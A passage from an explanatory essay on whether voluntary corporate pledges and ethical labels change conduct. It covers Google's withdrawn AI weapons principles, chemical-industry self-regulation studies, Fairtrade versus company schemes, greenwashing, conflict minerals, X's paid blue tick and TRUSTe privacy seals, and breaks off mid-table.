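Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Its list of prohibited uses may not have ruled out Maven itself. Software that picks out vehicles in a video does not injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the person watching the video does next.

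The principles did seem to affect what Google sold. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) told customers that the cloud division she ran would not pursue certain types of government contract. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. However, Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications JEDI required, so it may have given up a contract it was unlikely to win.

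Three former employees later tried to make the motto legally binding. Google had fired Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke in November 2019, after they campaigned against Google working for US Customs and Border Protection. Google said they had broken its data-security rules, which they denied. In November 2021 they sued for breach of contract in a California court. They argued that their employment contracts included the code of conduct, with its instructions not to be evil and to speak up, and that Google had fired them for following it.

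The code gives this argument some support. Employees can lose their jobs for failing to follow it, and Google promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a possible violation. The code does not say what should happen if the company itself violates the motto. The three dropped their suit in 2022 as part of a settlement, so no court decided whether the motto bound Google or was only puffery, meaning praise too vague to count as a factual claim.

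### Google withdraws its promise on weapons

In February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a new set that had no list of excluded applications. This removed the promises about weapons and surveillance that it had made less than seven years earlier.

Google's *Responsible AI* gives several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks that companies could look to. Google also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI. It wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". It said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweighed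 the risks.

The 2018 list had already applied that last test to technologies that might cause overall harm, but it excluded weapons whatever their benefits. Under the revision, Google weighs the harms and benefits of everything, including weapons.

Critics focused on this loss of fixed limits. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" compared with the old commitment. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi says the company has set a dangerous precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) concludes that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. It concedes that outsiders don't know how closely Google followed the old principles,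 but notes that its workers could at least cite them when objecting to a project.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement states the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that experts say this wording does not bind the Pentagon to those limits. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand. That was a third of the number who had signed in 2018, although the company had roughly doubled in size since then. Google told its staff that it worked "proudly" with the military.

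Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave Beatrice Nolan some explanations for the weaker response. Layoffs had made technology workers less secure, and companies hoped that AI might replace some of their engineers. Google had also shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest, which made organising harder.

The outside pressures had changed as well. In 2018 Google had given up a contract reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. When the AI developer Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. A firm keeps a pledge only while breaking it would do the firm more harm than good, and Google now had more to gain from breaking its pledge,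 while its staff were less able to punish it for doing so.

Some people left. A Google director left in June 2026, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, left after spending two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, insisted the company's AI principles "haven't changed". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the US and Israel. The Pentagon contract was still in force when she left.

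Google withdrew its promise about weapons 14 months before signing the contract, so strictly speaking it did not break the promise. Whoever writes a pledge can usually withdraw it, and the 2018 text included "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

### Do signatories behave better than other firms?

A single company's history cannot show what pledges usually do, because nobody knows how Google would have behaved without its motto. Researchers have tried to measure the typical effect by comparing firms that signed a pledge with similar firms that did not.

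The chemical industry provided an early test. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded a few years later with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to promise to follow principles and codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the programme's first decade, members did not need an outside auditor to confirm compliance, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that broke the promise.

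In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, by following 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with what was normal for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

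The UN Global Compact, founded in 2000, covers many more industries. To join, a chief executive writes to the UN Secretary-General to endorse its ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members must publish regular reports on their progress. The Compact can expel a company for not reporting, but it does not check whether the reports are true.

In "'Bluewashing' the Firm?" (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash studied almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010 to compare members of the United Nations Global Compact with non-members. They used ratings of firms' social and environmental records compiled for investors by the research firm KLD. Members improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on costly and fundamental ones. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members enjoyed the goodwill that comes with joining while avoiding expensive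 changes to their practices.

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. The association had previously held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well.

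For "The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance" (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita contacted 173 companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose, to ask who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board of directors had approved it. A board would normally vote on a major change in a company's purpose, so the chief executives probably did not think they were making one. For "Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?" (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita read the governance documents of more than a hundred signatories. Many companies had updated their guidelines since the statement, but they had generally not raised the status of anyone other than shareholders, and they still paid their directors in ways that rewarded a higher share price.

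Supporters of the statement can reply that it did not call for any changes, since the Roundtable presented it as a better description of how its members already behaved. That would make it mostly a claim about the present, which Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal tested in "Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?" by comparing signatories with other firms in the same industries. The signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying.

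This finding describes the kind of firm that signed, and cannot show whether signing had any effect. It also has a weakness as evidence about who signs, because nearly all of the Roundtable's members signed. The study therefore compares members of an association of big companies with non-members, and big companies have more sites to inspect and more inspectors interested in them.

### The Student Privacy Pledge

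The Student Privacy Pledge was closer to what technology companies now sign. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, launched it in October 2014. Companies that sold software to schools promised not to sell students' personal information or use it to target advertising, and to protect it with reasonable security. Fourteen companies signed at first, including Microsoft and the classroom network Edmodo. Google and Apple followed in January 2015, and several hundred companies eventually signed.

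In December 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Google was breaking the pledge by collecting the browsing histories of pupils who used its Chromebook laptops at school. Both of the pledge's sponsors publicly sided with Google, and the FTC announced no action. But Google told the EFF that it would switch off a setting that let its other services use some of the data. The complaint may therefore have had some effect, even though the sponsors thought it was baseless.

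In August 2022 the Forum removed a signatory for the first time. The company, Illuminate Education, made software that tracked attendance and grades, and hackers had stolen the records of about 820,000 current and former pupils from its systems in New York City alone. The Forum concluded that Illuminate had apparently failed to encrypt some of its student data, and referred the case to the FTC and the attorneys general of New York and California. In November 2025 those two states and Connecticut announced that Illuminate would pay $5.1 million, and the FTC also took action the next month.

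Edmodo was one of the original fourteen signatories. In 2023 the FTC accused it of collecting children's data without their parents' consent and using it for advertising. The FTC obtained an order for a $6 million penalty but suspended the penalty because Edmodo could not pay. The case was based on the federal children's online privacy law, which would have applied to Edmodo even if it had signed nothing.

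The Forum retired the pledge in 2025, saying that technology and policy had changed since 2014. By then, most states had passed student-privacy laws that required much of what companies had volunteered to do. No one seems to have compared signatories with other school-software companies, and a few well-known failures among several hundred firms do not show that signatories were worse. The failures do suggest that the list was a poor guide for schools trying to avoid bad suppliers, since Illuminate stayed on it until after the hackers had the data.

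### Why signatories can look worse

Adverse selection is a simpler explanation than the pledge causing chemical companies to pollute more, since dirtier companies were more likely to join. "Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection" (2003), by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, compared four trade associations' programmes and found that the possibility of expulsion affected which firms joined. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than their peers, while a forestry programme that had expelled members attracted firms that polluted less.

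Selection can easily explain why signatories have worse records, but it less easily explains why they improve more slowly. Suppose each member of a programme starts with 120 units of pollution and each other firm with 100. If members cut theirs to 108 and the others to 80, those are cuts of 10% and 20%. The members' higher starting point does not explain their smaller percentage cut. If anything, a dirty plant should find it easier to improve, because it has not yet made the cheap repairs.

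Pollution at the firms that joined might still have followed a different trend for some other reason. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to rule this out in "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013), using data on 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They identified influences that made a firm more likely to join Responsible Care, such as pressure from regulators, and used only the part of membership that those influences predicted. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. The method works only if the influences don't affect pollution in any other way. Pressure from regulators might well do so, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

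If membership really did slow firms down, one reason may be moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. In "When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires" (2021), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people online for a short job and told some of them that the employer was giving to charity. About 20% more workers cheated when told this, and the effect seemed to come from licensing. In "License to Ill" (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong reported that large firms that had done more good works later behaved more irresponsibly, though they studied only 49 firms. Executives may also relax after signing a pledge without feeling virtuous, simply because they expect critics and regulators to leave them alone, which is closer to what Berliner and Prakash have in mind.

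The measurements might also be wrong, because plants estimate their own figures for the Toxics Release Inventory. In "Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data" (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared reported emissions with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always reflect the large cuts plants reported. If members of Responsible Care reported more honestly than other firms, perhaps because the programme encouraged openness, they would look worse than they were.

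KLD's ratings have a different problem. "How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?" (Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2009) found that the environmental "concerns" KLD recorded about a company slightly helped to predict its later pollution and violations, but the "strengths" it recorded did not. Improvements that appear only in the softer measures are therefore less impressive.

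Selection is the best-supported of these explanations, though it probably doesn't fully explain the results for Responsible Care. Measurement error could account for a modest gap in any one study, but it would be a coincidence if errors in emissions reports, investors' ratings and court records all made signatories look worse. The evidence that signing causes bad behaviour comes mostly from one industry, while studies across a wider range of industries have failed to find that it causes good behaviour.

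### Pledges that did change conduct

In "Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents" (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to accidents at chemical plants from 1988 to 2005. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care made accidents 69% less likely, or about three fewer a year for every 100 plants. The same promise by the same firms apparently reduced explosions and leaks but not routine pollution.

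Self-interest is a plausible reason. An explosion can destroy the company's plant, kill its workers and appear on the evening news, so most managers would want to prevent one even without a code. They may have lacked the knowledge to do it, which a shared code of practice can supply. Legal emissions cost the firm little and hardly anyone notices them, and a code gives managers no new reason to spend money on reducing them.

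In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join the 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The country reached the second target a year early, but the agency measured the cuts from 1988, so the total included reductions that companies had made before the programme began. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) concluded that the programme still reduced releases significantly. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) examined the earlier trend and concluded that participants were mostly continuing cuts they had already begun.

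The evidence is stronger for the Amazon Soy Moratorium. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main companies trading Brazilian soy promised not to buy any grown on Amazon land cleared after July of that year. Holly Gibbs and colleagues, in "Brazil's Soy Moratorium" (2015), report that in the two years before the agreement, nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Brazilian Amazon had replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly during those years, so Robert Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) compared places the moratorium affected with places it did not. They estimated it had prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000.

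The soy traders had made a promise that could be checked by satellite, and environmental groups helped run the monitoring. A farmer who cleared forest for soy could lose access to most of the buyers, so the promise also affected farmers who had never signed it. But whether the traders kept it still depended on what it cost them. In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law to withdraw tax breaks from companies that take part in agreements stricter than Brazilian law.

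## Fair trade claims and control over a label's meaning

Brazil's soy traders made a promise that others could check with satellite images, which show whether a field was forest in July 2006. A claim to be "fair" is harder to check, because people disagree about what a fair price is. Nobody owns the word, so a company that uses it can decide what it means. The fair trade movement responded by writing a detailed definition and registering a symbol that only licensed companies may print. Other companies can still use similar words without a licence.

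### How certified fair trade works

The biggest fair trade scheme is Fairtrade, written as one word. Fairtrade International, based in Germany, sets its standards. IBTimes UK reports that small producers in developing countries own half of the system.

A coffee cooperative that wants to join Fairtrade applies to FLOCERT, an auditing company that belongs to Fairtrade International. An auditor visits, reads the accounts and interviews members. FLOCERT then audits the cooperative again during each three-year cycle. The cooperative pays for the application and the audits.

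Importers who buy a cooperative's coffee on Fairtrade terms must pay at least a minimum price, which Fairtrade raised in August 2023 from $1.40 to $1.80 a pound for washed arabica beans. If the market price is $1.30, the importer still pays $1.80. When the market price is above $1.80, the importer pays the market price. In both cases the importer adds a premium of 20 cents a pound, which goes to the cooperative as a whole. The members vote on how to spend it, commonly on schools, clinics and processing equipment.

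FLOCERT also audits traders to check that they paid what they owed and did not sell more Fairtrade coffee than they bought. The company whose brand is on the packet pays a national body, such as Britain's Fairtrade Foundation, a licence fee based on its sales for the right to print the Fairtrade Mark. Because the mark is a registered trademark, Fairtrade can sue an unlicensed user without proving that anyone treated a farmer unfairly.

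The mark guarantees less than many shoppers probably assume. For tea, cocoa, sugar and fruit juice, the rules let factories mix certified and uncertified crops, as long as they sell no more under the mark than they bought on Fairtrade terms. The tea in a bag carrying the mark may therefore come from a farm outside the scheme. FLOCERT is also not fully independent, because it belongs to the organisation that wrote the standard and takes fees from the businesses it audits, although an outside accreditation body checks its work.

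### Sainsbury's "Fairly Traded" tea

In 2017 Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain and then the world's largest retailer of Fairtrade goods, decided to take its own-brand Red Label and Gold Label teas out of the scheme and sell them as "Fairly Traded". According to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Farmers are clear*, the decision affected more than 229,000 small farmers.

The new scheme kept a guaranteed minimum price and a premium. The main change was who controlled the premium. Under Fairtrade, tea growers had decided how to spend it. Now they would draw up plans and share them with an advisory board of the Sainsbury's Foundation in London. In an open letter quoted by Sustainable Brands, African producers wrote that they owned their product and their premium, and that the plan would "bring about disempowerment".

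Mike Coupe, who ran Sainsbury's, argued that Fairtrade "might have been fit for purpose 25 years ago", according to Marketing Week's *Is this the beginning of the end for Fairtrade?* (2017). The company told edie, a sustainability news site, that it wanted to simplify a confusing range of ethical marks and strengthen its own brand. Those aims were hard to reconcile, since it was adding another mark to the range.

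Stella Creasy, a member of parliament, complained to the ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, which ruled in March 2018. Sainsbury's defended the scheme, saying that 50 independent experts had reviewed its standards, that Sainsbury's employees would hold only three of up to nine seats on the advisory board, and that the accountants PwC would examine the premium funds. It said it would reserve each producer group's premium for that group, and keep the money available for two years if it stopped buying the group's tea. It also pointed out that Fairtrade was designing special arrangements for other companies, and that some of these arrangements departed from the usual rules on prices and premiums.

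The regulator agreed with Creasy that the label was misleading, because shoppers were likely to take "Fairly Traded" as a description of tea from the official Fairtrade scheme. This confusion was likely because Sainsbury's sold some own-brand teas under each label, the "Fairly Traded" logo was plain black text in a box, and online grocery shoppers rarely study a page. But the regulator agreed with Sainsbury's that the label was not misleading about ethics. Shoppers would expect a fairly traded tea to involve fair prices and decent working conditions, and Sainsbury's had shown that it had a system for ensuring both.

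The second finding was generous, because several of the audits had not yet happened and the regulator was largely accepting a plan. The finding also shows that advertising rules could do little about the farmers' main objection. Few shoppers have a view on who should decide how to spend a tea premium, so a label cannot easily mislead them about it.

Sainsbury's dropped "Fairly Traded" after about four years. The Grocer's *Sainsbury's fairly traded tea* reports that the teas moved to Rainforest Alliance certification, which nearly all the producers already had. A campaigner from the charity Banana Link called this another downgrade, because the Rainforest Alliance guarantees no minimum price. Sainsbury's has since announced that it will convert all its own-brand black tea to Fairtrade. The Fairtrade Foundation expects this to bring the premium that farmers and workers earn to about £1 million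 a year. Sainsbury's called "Fairly Traded" a pilot but does not seem to have published a comparison showing whether farmers did better or worse under it.

### The case for company schemes

Mondelez, the American company that owns Cadbury, runs a larger scheme for cocoa called Cocoa Life. Cadbury Dairy Milk had carried the Fairtrade Mark in Britain since 2009. In 2016 Mondelez announced that it would replace the mark with the Cocoa Life logo and extend the programme to Cadbury's other chocolate. It promised that farmers would get at least as much value per tonne as before, though Cocoa Life has no guaranteed minimum price. The Fairtrade Foundation accepted the change and stayed on as a partner, and FLOCERT checked the flow of cocoa from farm to factory.

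Starbucks introduced C.A.F.E. Practices (Coffee and Farmer Equity), developed with the charity Conservation International, in 2004. Inspectors from outside companies score farms on about 200 criteria, including wages, child labour and water use. A certification firm, SCS Global Services, trains and oversees the inspectors. Suppliers must produce receipts showing how much of the price reached the farmer, but the scheme sets no minimum for that amount. In 2015 Starbucks announced that 99% of its coffee was "ethically sourced", based mostly on this programme. Less than a tenth of its coffee was Fairtrade at the time.

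That gap is the companies' best argument for running their own schemes. Fairtrade can certify only what buyers will take on its terms, and many certified cooperatives have to sell much of their crop as ordinary coffee or tea. A company's own scheme can cover everything the company buys. The company also saves the licence fee and can spend the money on whatever it thinks its suppliers need, such as new cocoa trees.

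Farmers' results under Fairtrade are also more mixed than the mark suggests. "The Effects of Fair Trade Certification" (2022), by Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn, found that certifying Costa Rica's coffee mills raised prices and farm owners' incomes, but found no gain for unskilled hired workers. "Fair Trade and Free Entry" (2015), by Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet, examined Guatemalan cooperatives, where any qualifying group could join. So many joined that each sold only part of its crop at the higher price, and the cost of certification used up most of the gain.

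None of this shows that company schemes do better. Researchers can study Fairtrade partly because its rules are public and stable, whereas a company can rewrite its own rules and usually holds the data. Reporters have also found serious abuses under both big company programmes. In 2022 a documentary on Britain's Channel 4 showed children working with machetes on Ghanaian farms that supplied Mondelez through Cocoa Life. In 2023 the news organisation Repórter Brasil reported that labour inspectors had found workers on a C.A.F.E.-approved farm in conditions that Brazilian law treats as slavery. Child labour occurs on Fairtrade cocoa farms too, so these cases reflect the limits of occasional inspections more than who owns the label.

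Who owns a label matters more when the scheme becomes expensive. A supermarket's managers can lower the minimum price in its own scheme if they find it too high, but they would have to persuade an organisation in which farmers hold half the votes to lower Fairtrade's.

### Fair Trade USA leaves the international system

Members of the certified movement have also disagreed about what "fair trade" means. Fairtrade International certified tea and banana plantations, but in coffee it accepted only cooperatives of small farmers. Its American member, Fair Trade USA, thought this excluded most of the people who needed help, including labourers on large coffee estates and smallholders who belonged to no cooperative. Fair Trade USA left the international system at the end of 2011 and began to certify both groups. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, called the new policy "Fair Trade for All" and aimed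 to double the scheme's impact by 2015.

Latin American cooperatives and some of the oldest fair trade companies, such as Equal Exchange, were furious. They had built the market to give small farmers a chance against estates, which can fill large orders more cheaply and reliably. They thought buyers would choose the estates if both could use the same words.

Both sides had a point, and their quarrel was more about what "fair" meant than about honesty. One side took it to mean decent treatment for the people who pick the coffee, while the other took it to mean changing who owns the farm. American shoppers ended up with two certified marks, "Fair Trade" and "Fairtrade", and probably few of them knew that the difference in spelling reflected a disagreement about land ownership.

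### When rival labels lower or raise a standard

Suppose 20 tea firms adopt a strict label that prevents 10 units of harm per firm, or 200 in total. An industry association then launches a laxer label that costs less and prevents 3 units per firm. If shoppers cannot tell the two apart, tea with the lax label sells nearly as well, and 15 of the 20 firms switch. Each switch reduces the harm prevented by 7 units, for a total loss of 105, while each newcomer that had no label before adds 3. The lax label therefore does net good only if it attracts at least 36 newcomers. The total would fall to 125 with 10 newcomers and rise to 245 with 50.

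The companies' argument about reach depends on the looser label attracting newcomers, while the critics' fear of a "race to the bottom" depends on firms switching to it from the strict one. The sum also leaves out the danger that the strict label might relax its rules to keep its remaining members. Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon (2014) reached a similar conclusion with a more careful model in "Competing Environmental Labels", finding that an environmental group's label can do more good alone than alongside an industry label, even if both labels are completely accurate.

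Competition between labels has sometimes made them stricter. In the 1990s, American forestry companies responded to the strict FSC label by creating the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, whose members at first reported on themselves. Environmental groups published comparisons of the two, and large buyers such as Home Depot announced that they preferred FSC wood. Christine Overdevest's "Comparing Forest Certification Schemes" (2010) describes how the industry programme responded by tightening its rules and bringing in outside auditors.

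Similarly, as protests against Sainsbury's grew, its competitor Waitrose announced that all 46 of its own-label teas would be Fairtrade by that October (Weinbren, 2017). In both cases, campaigners had publicized the difference between the labels so widely that buyers could not confuse them. Campaigners have enough money and attention to do this for only a few labels at a time.

### How common misleading green claims are

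Environmental claims are the only kind for which anyone has tried to measure the problem across a whole market. When the European Commission proposed the EU's new rules on green claims, it cited figures from a study it had published in 2020, in which researchers assessed 150 environmental claims on products and in advertisements. They judged 53.3% of the claims vague, misleading or unfounded, and found that 40% had no support. The two groups overlap, since a claim can be both vague and unsupported. A companion assessment of 232 labels found that almost half of the EU's ecolabels have weak checking or none.

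Later that year the Commission and national consumer authorities searched company websites and selected 344 green claims that looked doubtful. In 59% of cases the company had not provided easily accessible evidence, and in 42% the authorities had reason to think the claim was false or deceptive. Because the sample included only claims that looked doubtful, the 42% figure does not apply to green claims in general, though people often quote it as if it did.

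The figure of 53.3% is the better guide, but even with random sampling, 150 claims would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as misleading. TerraChoice, a Canadian marketing firm, examined more than 5,000 products in American and Canadian shops in 2010 and concluded that over 95% involved at least one "sin of greenwashing". The firm, which ran a certification programme, counted it as a sin to make a claim without readily available proof or certification.

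Advice to shoppers depends on whether a third of green claims are worthless or nearly all of them are. The evidence is consistent with about half, which is enough that a shopper learns little from an unchecked claim.

### Fairphone and "conflict-free" minerals

Fairphone, a Dutch company that sold its first phone in 2013, put the contested word "fair" in its name. It admits that nobody can make a completely fair phone, and presents the name as an aim. It publishes lists of its suppliers and has published a breakdown of what its phones cost to make, which few electronics companies do.

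Outsiders have checked some of Fairphone's claims. Its second phone was the first to use Fairtrade gold, which came from mines that FLOCERT had audited. But Fairphone itself decides which materials count towards the "fair" share of a phone and what qualifies each one. For some metals, such as cobalt, it has bought credits that pay for improvements at small mines, whether or not their metal ends up in its phones. Buyers can find this out from the company's reports but not from its name alone.

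Larger companies have usually made the narrower claim that their products are "conflict-free". The claim covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo have used to fund themselves. Since 2014 American law has required listed companies that need these metals to report on where the metals came from. "Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability" (Yong Kim and Gerald Davis, 2016) examines the first reports from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80% could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only 1% could say with confidence that they were conflict-free.

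Most of the evidence comes from a standard questionnaire. A phone maker sends it to its suppliers, who send it to their own suppliers, and the answers eventually identify the smelters that processed the metal. An industry programme audits the smelters, which are a good place to check because there are only a few hundred of them and ore from different mines cannot be told apart after it is melted together. Earlier in the supply chain, a scheme called ITSCI tags sacks of ore near the mine. In *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), the campaign group Global Witness reported that around 90% of the ore tagged in one Congolese district in early 2021 had not come from approved mines. ITSCI rejected the findings.

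American rules require an independent audit if a company chooses to call its products conflict-free. The auditor checks only whether the company designed a proper process for tracing its minerals and followed the process it described. The auditor does not have to establish where the minerals came from, so the audit, though useful, does not verify that the products are conflict-free.

A company can also become conflict-free by avoiding Congo, which does nothing for Congolese miners. "Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights" (Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea, 2016) estimated that the American law more than doubled infant deaths in villages near the affected mines, probably because families lost the income that paid for food and health care. Fairphone bought tin and tantalum from Congolese mines for this reason. Its phones and a phone with no Congolese metal could both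 be labelled "conflict-free".

### X's blue tick

The social network Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) introduced a blue tick in 2009, after people had impersonated celebrities. Staff confirmed who was behind an account before giving it a tick, and other networks copied the design. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 9 November it began selling the tick, with the word "verified", for $7.99 a month. Impostors bought ticks for fake accounts of Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, and Twitter suspended sales after two days. It resumed sales in December with more checks, such as a confirmed phone number, and in April 2023 began removing ticks from previously verified users who did not pay.

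The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that this deceived users, because X had kept the look of the old tick while dismantling the checks behind it. X said that people reviewed every application, but the Commission calculated from the number of reviewers and applications that a review took at most 53 to 79 seconds on average. Anonymous and fictitious accounts could qualify. To find out what the tick now meant, users had to click three times to reach a help page.

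UKE, the Polish regulator, notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that EU law does not require platforms to verify anyone. The Commission also did not object to selling ticks in itself. It contrasted X with Meta, which also sells them on Facebook and Instagram but asks buyers for a government identity document.

X replied that the change had been widely reported, that the old system had its own mistakes and controversies, and that the paid tick was meant to reduce fake accounts. The last argument has some merit, since $8 a month per account is a real expense for someone running thousands of spam accounts. But the fee is the same for an honest user and a single impostor, and a former Twitter employee told the Commission that it was trivial for a government trying to influence an election.

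X also disputed the Commission's main evidence about users, a 2023 survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought the tick still required proof of identity. X objected that the sample was small and American, and that the researchers had surveyed people soon after the change. These are fair criticisms of the exact figure, but they matter less because X conceded in its own risk assessment that some users might mistakenly think it had verified subscribers' identities. X also told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the tick.

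The Commission fined X €120 million, of which €45 million was for the tick and the rest for failings over advertising records and researchers' access to data. X paid while it appealed, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). In the European Economic Area, X now calls the tick's holders "Premium" instead of "verified", and tells them "it's business as usual". The tick is still blue, so users who don't read the label beside it may not notice the correction.

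X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, and the case was still pending in late September. On 24 September the American government applied to join the case on their side. Its reasons, given in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), concern the EU's power over American companies and the decision to hold Musk personally liable, not whether the tick misled anyone. The next day a Commission spokesman said the Commission was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). If the court annulled the fine on the American government's grounds, it might never decide whether a company may keep a trusted symbol after changing the symbol's meaning.

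## Privacy seals and certifiers paid by the firms they certify

X makes money from every tick it sells, which gives it little reason to turn applicants away. Companies that sell privacy seals to websites have had the same problem since the 1990s. The best known was TRUSTe, which started in California in 1997 as a nonprofit, with the EFF among its founders. It let websites display its seal if they met its requirements for handling visitors' personal data, and by January 2006 it had more than 1,500 members.

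### How a website got a seal and kept it

A website applied to TRUSTe and, if accepted, paid up to $7,999 a year. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier like this earns a fee for each certificate it issues and nothing for rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe also kept its requirements easy to meet. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. Some of its later rules repeated existing duties. For example, federal law already required commercial emailers to let people unsubscribe, and the credit card networks already required sites to encrypt card numbers.

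TRUSTe then relied mainly on the applicant's description of its own practices. This suited a certifier with a small staff, and it made TRUSTe less likely to discover problems. TRUSTe denied that the process was a formality. In a blog post answering Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, applying did some good, though TRUSTe did not say how many of the 12% had failed and how many had given up.

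According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2015) against TRUSTe, members had to put a "Click-to-verify" seal on their privacy policy page, with a link to TRUSTe's website. Each new member therefore advertised TRUSTe, and famous members such as Microsoft and eBay made the seal more attractive to little-known sites. Visitors got less than the seal implied, because TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited them from relying on its certifications.

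Visitors who felt cheated could complain to TRUSTe's "Watchdog" service. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its operations, privacy statement or privacy practices. None led TRUSTe to revoke a seal or inspect a member's premises. Many of the complaints may have been trivial or outside TRUSTe's rules, but that probably doesn't explain why TRUSTe required no changes at all. Dismissing a complaint was much easier for TRUSTe than upholding it, which meant extra work and an argument with a paying member.

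TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, and gave the example of Gratis Internet, which it had publicly expelled before New York's attorney general sued the company. The example is a weak defence, because TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004, after users complained, and cleared it. The attorney general's case revealed that Gratis had sold the names, addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

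Members had to renew the seal to keep it. TRUSTe promised to review each member every year, but it could lose a customer if the review was strict, and skipping the review saved money.

### Edelman's test of certified sites

To find out whether the seal was informative, Edelman used data on sites' actual behavior, collected by a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software visited websites automatically, typed a new email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. On a separate virtual computer, it installed every program a site offered and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

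Edelman checked about half a million of the most visited websites, according to a large American internet provider, against the member lists of TRUSTe and its competitor BBBOnLine.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
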